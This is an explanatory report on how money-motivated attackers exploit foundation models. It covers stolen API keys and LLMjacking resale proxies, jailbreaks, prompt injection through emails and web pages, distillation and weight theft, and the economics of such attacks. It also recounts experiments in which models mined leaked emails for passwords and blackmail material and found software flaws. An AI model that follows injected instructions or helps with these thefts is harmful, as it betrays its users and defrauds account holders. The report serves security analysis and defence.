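# Securing foundation models against attackers motivated by money

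## What can an attacker take from a foundation model, and who wants it?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that many different products share. The chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models, as do coding assistants, search engines and customer-service programs from companies that have never trained a model. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that more than 9 million developers a month build with Google's models alone.

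Some people try to make money from foundation models without permission, by running them at someone else's expense, cheating the people who rely on them, or copying them. Defending against this takes ordinary computer security, since an attacker can use a stolen password to get into an AI account just like any other account. It also takes newer methods, because anyone who can add text to a model's input has some chance of changing what the model does.

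### How a model is built, served and billed

A model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, arranged in connected layers. The security engineer Rescorla (2026) describes how they work in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. Text goes into the first layer, the result goes into the next, and so on until an answer comes out. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the output is closer to what the developer wants. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages. The developer then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of examples, such as sample conversations or answers that human or AI reviewers have graded.

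Rescorla puts the cost of this initial training in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Adjusting the model later and running it are comparatively cheap, though running the most capable models still requires specialised hardware. The finished weights are files, so anyone with a copy and the hardware can run the model without its developer's involvement and without paying to train it.

Most of the leading developers therefore keep their weights secret. They run the model on computers they control, and customers reach it through an app or an API, which lets programs send requests to the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor or withdraw its use. Rescorla wrote in July 2026 that the most capable models were all closed, although recent Chinese open-weight models were competitive on some tasks. Pichai put downloads of Google's small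 open-weight Gemma models at over 900 million.

Consumers use the apps for free or pay for a subscription. Businesses that connect through the API generally pay for each token they send and receive. A token is a small piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. The key does not identify the person using it, so anyone who has it can spend the owner's money.

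A model by itself only produces output such as text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment service. As Rescorla describes it, a wrapper program sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools, with a description of each. To use a tool, the model returns a specially structured response that names it. The wrapper runs the tool and passes the result back, without notifying the user, and the cycle repeats until the model can give a final answer. To book a meeting, for example, an agent might look up two colleagues' calendars and then create an invitation. Adding another tool takes little more than adding its description to the list, which helps explain why developers have given agents so many.

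Two features of models that use tools help attackers. First, tool results, including web pages and emails written by strangers, enter the model as text, just as the user's instructions do. Second, a model does not follow rules written by a programmer. Rescorla points out that it can respond differently to nearly identical inputs, or even to the same input, so good behaviour in testing does not guarantee good behaviour later. An attacker can keep trying inputs until one produces the failure he wants.

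### Five things an attacker can turn into money

Attackers target computing time that someone else pays for, the model's help with a crime, its users' data and money, influence over its answers, and its capabilities or weights.

Computing time is the simplest thing to steal. If a programmer publishes code online and forgets to remove an API key, a stranger can use the key or sell access to it. At a price of $2 per million tokens, a billion stolen tokens would leave the programmer with a $2,000 bill. A large company might not notice the same theft. Pichai reported that nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year, and a billion is only 0.1% of a trillion. He also said Google was short of capacity to meet demand, and this scarcity makes stolen computing time more valuable.

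A criminal may care more about what the model can do than about who pays for it. A fraudster who speaks no German could have a model write a hundred letters in the style of a German bank, each tailored to its recipient. Developers train their models to refuse requests like this, and many add classifiers, which are separate models that flag suspicious requests or outputs. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The fraudster might try one by presenting the letters as training material for bank staff. Often he would not need a jailbreak, because a request for a polite letter about an overdue payment looks innocent by itself.

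Rescorla considers the safeguards on closed models modestly effective and notes that sophisticated users can turn to open-weight models, whose behaviour nobody constrains. If that is right, a criminal benefits from jailbreaking a closed model mainly when it does the task better than the best open-weight model they can run. The difference is probably small for writing a bank letter but could be large for breaking into a well-defended network.

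Agents put the users themselves at risk. A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material that a model reads, which make the model act for the attacker and against its user. Rescorla's example is an email that makes an agent send the user's mail to an outsider when the user asks for a summary. People often confuse prompt injections with jailbreaks, and both exploit the model's unpredictability. But a user who types a jailbreak is the attacker, whereas a user whose agent reads a prompt injection is the victim and may never see the hidden text.

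How much an attacker can take this way depends on what the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement of December 2026, describes an assistant that works across a user's apps. It can detect that a television the user bought has dropped in price, check the shop's policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. In November OpenAI began a limited trial of a payment feature for these assistants. According to Sacra, an investor research firm, the user reviews each purchase and confirms it by face or fingerprint, and the card network supplies substitute payment details so the agent never receives the real ones. That design should make card theft through the agent much harder. It gives less protection to a user who carelessly approves a purchase that an attacker's web page steered the agent towards.

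Attackers can profit from influencing a model's answers because people now ask chatbots what to buy. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) mentions users choosing business software and planning renovations, and reports that advertising in ChatGPT reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. OpenAI labels the advertisements, keeps them separate from the answers, and states that they do not influence what ChatGPT recommends. Sellers therefore cannot buy a place in the answer itself, so some have a reason to get there by other means. The maker of a mediocre accounting program could publish dozens of fake independent reviews in the hope that a model searching the web will read them and recommend the program. A buyer who followed that recommendation would get worse software, with no advertising label to make them suspicious.

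The most expensive thing an attacker can take is the model itself, either by distillation or by stealing the weights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones. It becomes an attack when someone collects the outputs without permission, at scale, to train a competing model. A start-up might open thousands of accounts under false names, send in hundreds of thousands of programming problems, and train its own model on the answers. Stealing the weights means copying the model's own files, as an employee might do in order to sell them. Distillation yields an imitation that is likely to be best on the subjects the copier asked about, while someone who steals the weights has the original and, since fine-tuning is cheap, could also try to train away its refusals.

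Only some of these losses can be undone. The owner of a stolen API key can cancel it within minutes of noticing the theft. A bank may reverse a fraudulent payment, and a search provider can drop a fake review site from its results. But nobody can take back copied weights, or the model's answers once a competitor has saved them.

### Who the attackers are

Fraudsters who work alone have little money and often little technical skill. They mostly want cheap access to the model and its help, and they tend to depend on other people's methods and tools. Organised criminals can divide the labour, so that one member steals account details while another writes the messages and a third moves the money. They can also spend weeks developing a way to hijack agents if they expect to use it on thousands of victims.

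Resellers gather access to models from stolen keys, fraudulent sign-ups or shared subscriptions, and sell it. Their customers include criminals who want anonymity, people who want a lower price, and people who live where the provider does not offer its service. Many of them would not think of themselves as taking part in a crime. Customers also take a risk, because a reseller who forwards their requests can read them.

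Marketers want to influence models' answers, and most of what they do is lawful. Publishing accurate product pages that models can easily read is ordinary marketing, but hiding instructions to the model in those pages is prompt injection. Fake reviews and paid mentions fall somewhere between, and the law on them varies.

Competing AI developers want capabilities. They have engineers, budgets and a legitimate business, so they can make much better use of copied material than a street criminal could. They also have more to lose from a lawsuit, at least where a court can reach them. Insiders are employees and contractors who already have the access that other attackers must break in to get. They may have no use of their own for the weights or customer records and so need a buyer, who could come from any of the other groups.

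Attackers reach a model by different routes. Rescorla lists the parties to a typical deployment, including the provider, its customers, the sources of training data, and the outside data and systems that the model uses, and warns that misbehaviour by any one of them can corrupt the whole system. A reseller or a competitor is usually a customer. The marketer puts a fake review on a web page that the model reads, and the fraudster hides an instruction in an email. The insider works for the provider. A defence against one route, such as stricter checks on new customers, does not block the others.

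Attackers with other motives use many of the same techniques but choose their targets differently. Someone who wants money will usually stop when the attack costs more than it brings in, and will attack any victim who is profitable enough. An intelligence service wants particular secrets from particular people, and may spend far more on them than any criminal buyer would pay. A saboteur wants to cause damage and a publicity-seeker wants attention, whereas a thief making money from a stolen account wants to go unnoticed. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks those who might steal model weights by their resources, from amateurs to the most capable states.

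These groups overlap. A company that copies a foreign rival's model to sell a cheaper product has a commercial motive, but its government may gain a stronger AI industry without having ordered the copying. A criminal who has broken into a developer's network can sell that access to a spy. A hobbyist who publishes a jailbreak for attention gives fraudsters a free tool, and an extortionist threatens disruption to get paid. The provider may see only a cluster of odd accounts and often can't reliably tell the motive behind them, so most defences have to work without that knowledge.

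### How many people use the main services

Companies publish user numbers irregularly and count different things. OpenAI gave its latest total in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, updated the count for its Gemini app with its October results, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) compares that count with those from earlier quarters. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* collects company statements and outside estimates for other services.

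| Service | Users | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's products, chiefly ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Weekly users, September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gemini app | Over 1 billion | Monthly active users, October 2026 | Rijo |
| AI Mode in Google Search | Over 1 billion | Monthly active users, July 2026 | Pichai |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Monthly users, May 2025; no newer total | The News in Data |
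| Claude | About 245 million | Outside estimate of monthly users, May 2026; Anthropic publishes no total | The News in Data |
| Grok, from xAI | 117 million | Monthly users, March 2026 | The News in Data |

Adding these rows together would count many people more than once, because they use several of the services. A weekly count is also stricter than a monthly one, because it leaves out people who used a service that month but not that week. Independent estimates can differ considerably from the companies' figures. In May 2026 the analytics firm Sensor Tower, applying one method to every app, estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users, while Google reported 900 million. Sensor Tower also estimated about 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, which independently supports the claim that more than a billion people use these models.

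Far fewer people use agents, which expose their users to the most direct losses. The Chinese technology outlet 三易生活 (2026) reported in *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* that OpenAI's two main agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, had over 35 million weekly users, or about 3 per cent of the company's weekly total. Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in August 2026. By October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), though some may never have returned after signing up.

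User counts also leave out API traffic, where one customer may be a company serving millions of people. According to Rijo, Google's APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up from 7 billion a year before. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day, all of it used through customer accounts.

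## When does an attack pay, and how does a larger user base change that?

An attacker who wants money has to earn more from the people he succeeds against than he spends on everyone he tries. A simple formula expresses this:

profit = N(qv − c) − F

Suppose an attacker targets N people. Each attempt costs him c and succeeds with probability q, and each success earns him v. Developing the attack costs him F, however many people he targets.

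In an invented example, a criminal spends $50,000 developing a hidden instruction that makes AI agents send him money. Each attempt costs 1 cent, and one in 10,000 succeeds and brings in $500. The average attempt therefore brings in 5 cents, for a profit of 4 cents. With a million targets, he makes $40,000 from the attempts, $10,000 less than he spent on development. He breaks even at 1.25 million targets, and at a billion he would gain about $40 million.

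The larger user base helps the attacker only because he makes money on the average attempt. If each attempt cost 6 cents, he would lose a cent per attempt on average, or about $10 million across a billion targets.

The $40 million is also far too high, because the formula assumes that nothing changes as the attack grows, when in practice defenders respond. Suppose the criminal can reach 100,000 people an hour. He needs twelve and a half hours to recover his costs, so he loses money if the provider blocks the instruction within twelve. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that an attack on millions of people is hard to hide and alerts other criminals as well as defenders.

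Other criminals reduce an attacker's income. Florêncio and Herley note in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that some weaknesses work for everyone who tries them, so attackers end up in the same accounts and have to share the money. If five criminals used the same hidden instruction against the same people, each could expect 1 cent per attempt, which is what an attempt costs. Targets also overlap, since someone who uses three AI products is counted three times in N but may have only one bank account to empty.

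The criminal then has to turn what he steals into money he can keep. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit money mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley writes that a mule is useful only once or twice before transactions start to bounce, and that recruiting mules is therefore the bottleneck in stealing bank passwords. If the criminal in the example could cash out only 1,000 thefts, he would make the most profit, $350,000, by stopping at about 10 million targets, and the other 990 million users would add nothing to it.

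### Why most possible attacks never happen

Florêncio and Herley asked why so few internet users were harmed when most ignored most security advice. In one survey, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, yet estimates put the share who had an account hijacked in a given year below 5%. If security were only as strong as its weakest link, criminals should have been robbing the careless majority repeatedly.

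They argue that someone who attacks millions of people earns only the average return per person, because he can't tell in advance which of them are careless and has to pay for the failed attempts too. If enough people are careful, the whole attack loses money and he drops it, which also protects the careless.

They give the example of people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of people do this, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people he tries. If that account holds $100, he can't afford to spend more than a hundredth of a cent on each person. If 100 rivals have the same idea and share the money, he can afford only a hundredth of that. The bank may also stop the transfer.

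When an attack takes human effort for each victim, the attacker also has to pick out the few people worth attacking. Herley uses simple probability to show how difficult this is. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to pay for his time, he must find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among good targets than among everyone else. Such a sign is very hard to find. Even for mammograms, which have been studied for decades, Herley's figures imply that a scan flags women who have cancer only about 14 times as often as women who don't.

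Companies often fail to stop the attacks that do pay, and Anderson explains why in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He argues that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology, because the party who could protect a system is often not the one who loses when it fails. When a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the burden of proof fell on the bank in the United States but on the customer in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security.

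A software product that many people use attracts outside developers, whose work attracts more users, so the first company to grow large can dominate its market. Anderson considers it rational for companies competing for that position to ship early and fix security in a later version, and to leave out protections that would make developers' work harder. AI companies that compete to have others build on their models are probably under similar pressure.

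Anderson also thought attackers had a statistical advantage. If a large program has a million rare bugs, an attacker who tests it for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one. A defender with 10 million hours will find thousands, but probably not the same one. Language models fit this description well, since nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the inputs they might receive. Anderson allowed for exceptions, and the most relevant here is that a single fix can sometimes remove many bugs.

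### One model behind many products

Suppose 100 companies each offer a shopping assistant with 100,000 users. If every assistant ran on a different model, the criminal in the invented example would have to spend $50,000 on each one to make $4,000 from its users, so he would attack none of them. If all 100 run on the same model and the same hidden instruction works on every one, he spends the $50,000 once and makes $400,000. Companies that are each too small to attract him can therefore become a target by using the same model.

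This depends on the same attack working across products. Products that share a model still differ in their tools, instructions and filters. If the criminal had to spend another $5,000 adapting the attack to each assistant, he would again lose money on every one. Most of the cost of adaptation is skilled labour, which AI can now supply.

Sharing a model also removes a protection that internet users used to have without knowing it. Florêncio and Herley conclude that a great many people can be careless without being harmed, as long as they are careless in different ways. One person uses a dog's name as a password and another uses a football team, and neither habit is common enough to be worth attacking. Users of a popular model lose this protection because they all share the model's weaknesses.

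Shared information can have the same effect as a shared model. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) studies AI trading agents that all read one feed. In a simulation on historical data, one false post led each agent to make about $16,000 of trades that it would not otherwise have made. Posting costs almost nothing, no matter how many agents read the post. The study estimates that an attacker trading ahead of the agents could make about $10 from each, though it did not measure this. The attacker would also need capital and a brokerage account.

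However, a provider that runs the model on its own computers can protect everyone at once. It can retrain the model, add a filter or close an account, and users don't have to install anything. Protecting users was much harder with older software that they had to update themselves. Florêncio and Herley cite a 2009 report that 80% of users were running versions of Flash, a browser plug-in, without the latest security fixes. Open-weight models still have some of this problem, because their developers have no effective way to update the safeguards on downloaded copies (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*).

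Whether central control outweighs the larger prize depends on what the provider can fix. Blocking one hidden instruction is easy once someone has noticed it, but removing the underlying weakness is much harder. If the criminal can get round the block by spending $500 on a new wording, he needs only 12,500 more targets to recover that cost. The attack might then stay profitable even if the provider blocks each new wording within an hour. A fix for the whole class of attack would force him to start again with a new F.

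### Tailored attacks and what they cost in 2025

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that AI will overturn the older economics. It observes that attackers have had to choose between putting a lot of work into one valuable target, such as a bank, and using the same crude attack on millions of people. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, is an example of the second approach. It works because nearly everyone wants their files back. Most victims probably have something on their computer that they would pay more to keep private, but finding it used to require a person to read through everything.

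A language model can do that reading, so it could raise v, the gain from each victim, without much human labour. Carlini and colleagues also expect it to lower F. Criminals have mostly ignored programs with a few thousand users, because finding a flaw takes skilled work and so few victims bring in too little to cover its cost. Such programs are often badly protected, and a model might find their flaws cheaply. It wouldn't have to be reliable, since a criminal who fails in 10% of his attempts because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist loses only about 10% of his income.

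Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first searched for passwords, card numbers and social security numbers. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and nearly a third of the items it flagged as passwords were false alarms. A language model found over 600, with fewer than 5% false alarms. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. They calculated that the model was the better choice if a stolen password was worth more than 40 cents. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the totals, because people email passwords far less often now.

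The second search was for material that a blackmailer could use. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, all of one employee's emails at a time and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. It correctly identified one man as having an affair with a colleague. No single email revealed this, so the model had to infer from the tone and content of many messages which woman was his wife. Only this model could do it reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. A total of $3,000 would be $20 per employee.

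They tried a range of other attacks, all on public data, their own files or test accounts:

| What the model did | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for flaws in 200 little-used browser extensions | 3 serious flaws and 16 moderate ones, after people had checked 54 reports | $270 |
| Operated a bank's website to send $500 | Completed the form in 11 clicks and 7 text entries | $3 |
| Listened to 680 Enron phone recordings | 3 conversations that clearly incriminated the company | Up to $15 |
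| Searched a million images from the web for financial information | 12 images with real sensitive details | About 1 cent per image |
| Altered the login code on 5 kinds of web server to steal passwords | Worked on all 5, though one needed a restart that the model could not complete | Not given |

The web-server test is directly relevant to the cost of adapting an attack because the researchers gave the model the same instructions for all five servers, which ran different software written in four programming languages.

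Carlini and colleagues concluded that all of their attacks were probably still too expensive to make money in May 2025. This is plainly right for the image search, which works out at over $800 for each useful image. Finding a serious flaw in an extension cost $90, which was probably also too much, because each extension had fewer than 1,000 users, and companies with millions of users were paying an average of only $501 for reports of a similar kind of flaw. Finding the affair would have been profitable only if one man's secret was worth more than the cost of reading 150 people's mail.

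The bank transfer is different because a cheaper model would not make it more feasible. Spending $3 to steal $500 would already be very profitable, but the attacker would first need a flaw in the bank's website, which the researchers simulated. The real bank also asks customers for a second confirmation before they pay someone new, and that would have stopped the transfer.

### What cheaper labour has changed since

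Carlini and colleagues expected falling prices to make their attacks profitable. They cite an estimate that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen 9- to 900-fold over three years, depending on the task. Prices kept falling in 2025. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) reports that a million output tokens cost $60 from OpenAI's o1 model in January and $8 from its newer o3 model five months later. A fall of that size would cut the cost of a $3,000 search for blackmail material to $400. The actual saving could be smaller, since a newer model may use more tokens for the same task.

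*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype that uses a language model to carry out a ransomware attack from start to finish, including a ransom note that refers to the victim's own files. One run cost about 70 cents. Such a low cost makes Herley's problem of choosing targets much easier. Suppose again that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and that a success brings in $1,000. When each attempt takes $50 of human labour, the attacker must succeed once in 20 attempts to break even, so he needs a sign that is about 500 times more common among good targets than among other people. At 70 cents an attempt, he needs one success in about 1,400, and the sign has to be only about seven times more common. At 5 cents, he can profitably attack everyone.

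As a result, some of the reassurances from 2011 are now less convincing. Florêncio and Herley doubted that thieves would profit much from people who use the same password for Facebook and their bank, partly because nobody could practically search a thousand stolen Facebook accounts for clues to the bank username. A language model can do this easily. Manheim, in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, calls such targets "secure by apathy", meaning they were safe only because attacking them wasn't worth anyone's time. The dog's-name attack is still hard to make profitable, though. Even at a tenth of a cent per person, the attacker would spend $1,000 to reach his one account with $100 in it.

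Models have also become much better at finding software flaws. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular programs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites a report by Mozilla that Anthropic's Mythos model identified 271 bugs for one version of its Firefox browser, 180 of them rated high severity. The paper cautions that a list of bugs is not a working attack, and that the price of a dependable attack remains above the cost of running the model. In this case the defender also found the bugs first. Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, predicted that AI would narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, reasoning that defenders started behind and had more to gain. The Firefox result fits that prediction for a well-funded browser. It is less encouraging for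 browser extensions whose developers don't answer email, and only one of the developers Carlini and colleagues contacted replied.

Cheap labour does much less to remove the other limits on profit. It does not make victims richer, and experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) largely agreed that the size of a ransom depends on the victim's finances, backups and insurance, and hardly at all on the attacker's skill once he is competent. Cheap labour also makes competition worse, because an attack that becomes cheaper for one criminal becomes cheaper for his rivals. Phishing, which uses fake messages to steal passwords, was already overcrowded by 2009. Herley and Florêncio judged it a low-skill, low-reward business with too many people chasing the same victims, as Claburn reported in *Phishing Doesn't Pay, Microsoft Finds* (2009).

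Researchers disagree about how much these remaining limits matter. Zhuo and colleagues believe that the shortage of skilled labour was most people's main protection. Agents can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so in their view even a very low success rate will pay. That is true only if the attacker can collect the proceeds, and they say little about how he would do so.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs of the change in a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They found little disruption, with AI mainly helping where criminals had already automated heavily, such as social media bots and some romance scams. They identified the dull work of administration, managing customers and cashing out as a key barrier to growth. Their evidence covers the ordinary criminal underground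 but not organised crime groups or states. It also dates from before March 2026, so it doesn't cover what criminals have done with the stronger models released since.

The older economics still looks sound, at least on cashing out. A model can answer customers' messages and write to potential mules, but every mule still needs a real bank account, which the bank can close. This gives criminals a reason to prefer goods they can sell without moving a victim's money. Stolen access to an AI model is one of them, because the buyer pays willingly and has no reason to ask a bank to reverse the payment.

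## How is stolen access to models sold?

Security researchers call the unauthorised use of someone else's paid model access LLMjacking (LLM stands for large language model), and some call it token jacking. Sysdig, the security company that coined "LLMjacking", explains in *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* that it appeals to thieves because running a model gets expensive quickly and the victim pays the whole cost.

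In May 2024, Sysdig described the first known attack in *LLMjacking*. The attackers broke into a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a popular framework for building websites. They stole cloud credentials from it and tried them on ten hosted model services. Sysdig believed they meant to sell the access to other criminals. In *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek*, it later reported finding more than a dozen proxy servers that used credentials stolen from customers of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft.

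The best-known early case involved Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* identifies the group responsible as Storm-2139. Microsoft sued the group, and Sysdig notes that the complaint accuses the defendants of using DALL-E, an image model, to make abusive pictures. Some users evidently want stolen access for protection as well as a lower price, because a provider that notices the abuse closes the victim's account instead of theirs.

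Most of what outsiders know about the trade comes from companies that sell protection against it. They investigate real break-ins, but they choose which ones to publish and have a commercial reason to pick alarming ones. The most detailed account is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled for victims on several clouds. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some criminals in these cases specialised in breaking in and others in selling the access.

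### Where the keys come from

The easiest keys to steal are ones that programmers publish by mistake. Google found attackers collecting them from public code on GitHub, a site where developers store and share programs. Other keys are in configuration files that anyone can download from a badly set-up web server.

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, measured how fast thieves act on such a find. The researcher left fake Amazon cloud credentials on decoy servers and received an alert whenever anybody tried to use one. Over six days a single operator, working from six rented machines, took 53 of them. Within ten seconds of each theft, the operator's script tried the credentials on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from various developers. The script also looked for files in which programmers keep OpenAI and Anthropic keys, and it disguised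 its requests as visits from AI companies' own web crawlers. No owner could cancel a key within ten seconds, though an owner who cancelled it within the hour would still avoid most of the bill.

Thieves also take access from infected computers. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* gives the example of a pirated video game that carries an infostealer, a program that copies API keys and login data from the browser. The login data includes the record that keeps a user signed in, so a thief who loads it into his own browser needs no password. One group in Google's report tricked people into handing over the same data. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), the group set up a fake application form for joining a community of AI users. The page sent visitors to the real AI service and had them copy a block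 of text from it. The text contained the victim's active login, which let the group bypass both the password and the second confirmation step.

Poisoned software packages can collect keys from thousands of developers at once. Programmers build on free packages from public libraries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. Unit 42, a security team at Palo Alto Networks, describes two campaigns, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, whose packages copy every credential they find on a developer's machine and then infect the packages that developer publishes. Unit 42 thinks the stolen credentials could supply resellers for years. That seems overstated for keys whose owners have heard about the attack and can cancel them, but it could be right for keys whose owners never learn that they installed an infected package.

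Thieves are particularly interested in LiteLLM, an open-source program that companies use to send requests to several model providers. It holds a key for each provider, so a single break-in can yield all of them. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) reports that attackers in Google's cases exploited a flaw in LiteLLM to turn an ordinary user's key into an administrator's.

Criminals now use AI agents for some of this searching. Moses, writing on Amazon's security blog, reports that the company's decoy servers received requests from such agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing a system's security by attacking it, and their requests included their working memory from the campaigns. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* adds that the agents were after the keys stored in LiteLLM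 and in Dify, a program for building AI applications. Decoys record only attempts, so this evidence doesn't show how many real keys the agents obtained.

A thief who gets into a company's cloud account may not need to find a model key, because he can create one. Stolen or exposed cloud credentials were the most common way in among Google's cases, according to The Hacker News. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of these cases the victim had never switched on any AI service and the intruders did so themselves, so even a company that doesn't use AI can receive a large bill for it. In November 2025, Sysdig watched an attacker use credentials from a publicly readable storage folder to gain full control of a victim's Amazon account in under ten minutes, and then use its models.

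Finally, some servers require no key. Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines sometimes connect those machines to the internet without a password. The owner of such a server mostly loses computing capacity. If the server passes requests on to a paid provider, as LiteLLM does, the owner also gets the provider's bill.

### How thieves test what they have found

A list of 10,000 stolen keys is worth little until someone has sorted it, because many will no longer work and others will belong to accounts without access to the models customers want.

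Thieves test keys automatically and try not to attract attention. Some of the attackers in Google's report asked the model for a single-token reply, which kept their use too low to set off an alert. The security firm Datadog studied a more elaborate routine on Amazon's cloud (summarised by the security news account O RLY CYBER, 2026). The software checks that a credential works, lists the models the credential can access in each region, then sends a short greeting with the reply capped at four tokens. Some tools look up how much credit the account holds, and some look specifically for access to Anthropic's Claude models.

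At $2 per million tokens, a four-token reply costs less than a thousandth of a cent, and the victim pays for it. This means c in the profit formula is close to zero, so a thief can make money even if almost none of the keys on the list work.

People who look for unprotected servers test them in a similar way. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Pillar recorded on its decoys between December 2025 and January 2026. A network of bots searched the internet for exposed AI servers. Machines connected to a website called silver.inc then tested the servers, usually two to eight hours after a scan found them, to see which models they ran and how well they answered. The website sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the official price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram, and took PayPal and cryptocurrency.

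The 35,000 attack sessions that Cohen and Fogel counted are a poor measure of the campaign, though others often repeat the figure as one. By late January, 60 per cent of the traffic came from a different attacker, who was looking for servers that connect models to files and databases. The count also doesn't distinguish between servers that someone looked at briefly and servers that someone used.

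*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that the fraud-detection company Vectoral set up to look like carelessly configured model servers. In four weeks, they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 internet addresses. About three quarters of the requests only checked what the server was running. Just 6 per cent of the addresses were used to ask a model to write anything, and their requests averaged about 60 per decoy per day. Real servers with good models might attract more use, since a decoy gives visitors little reason to return.

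The visitors who did ask for text were often checking that the model was genuine. The most common test was a riddle about a farmer whose sheep run away, with different numbers each time so that a stored answer would fail. One visitor asked for the product of 17 and 19 more than 6,000 times. Jailbreak attempts came from only about 33 addresses. Most of these people seem to have been finding out what they could use or sell, and had little interest in getting a model to misbehave.

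### Why one key can run up a million-dollar bill

Unlike a stolen credit card, which soon reaches its limit, a stolen API key may have no spending limit, or one far above what its owner normally spends. Unit 42 explains that providers can't predict how much a customer will need, since a single program may send a model thousands of requests in a row. Many therefore don't cap usage, to avoid interrupting customers' work, and bill for it at the end of a billing period. A company that normally spends $50 a day might not look at its account until the monthly invoice arrives.

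Some services limit use. Amazon, for example, restricts how many requests an account can make to Bedrock each minute, but intruders sometimes apply for a higher limit in the victim's name, according to *Resource Hijacking*, a catalogue of attack methods from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Unit 42 reports that an intruder with a privileged account can also remove spending limits and turn off the alerts.

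Google compares the result with cryptojacking, in which criminals use other people's computers to produce cryptocurrency. Cryptojackers can use only the machines they have broken into, so the cost builds up gradually. A stolen model key gives access to the provider's enormous data centres, so charges can rise much faster. Google saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Duggan, who runs a small security company, had earlier reported that a non-profit that evaluates AI systems lost about $600,000 over three weeks, or nearly $29,000 a day, through one stolen key.

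These figures show that very large losses happen, but not how large a typical loss is. As Duggan points out, Google does not disclose how many incidents it handled, how many victims there were or what they lost in total, and it chose which cases to show. A firm that loses $300 to a stolen key is also unlikely to call in Mandiant. Some older figures estimate what a thief could spend, not what any victim paid. For example, Red Sky Alliance cites research that put a victim's exposure at $46,000 a day with one of Anthropic's early models and over $100,000 with a later one.

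### Transfer stations and Jet Night

Few customers want to buy a raw key that might stop working in an hour, so resellers put a proxy between the customer and the model to provide a service that keeps working. Chinese-speaking sellers call such a service a "transfer station", and Google calls it an "LLM mixer".

Suppose a student buys $10 of credit from a transfer station. She gets a key the seller made up and sets her coding program to send requests to the seller's address. When a request arrives, the seller's proxy checks her balance, picks one of the hundreds of real keys in its pool and forwards the request to the provider under that key. The proxy then returns the answer to her and deducts the price from her credit. If the owner of the real key cancels it, the proxy switches to another without her noticing. The provider sees only requests that appear to come from paying accounts.

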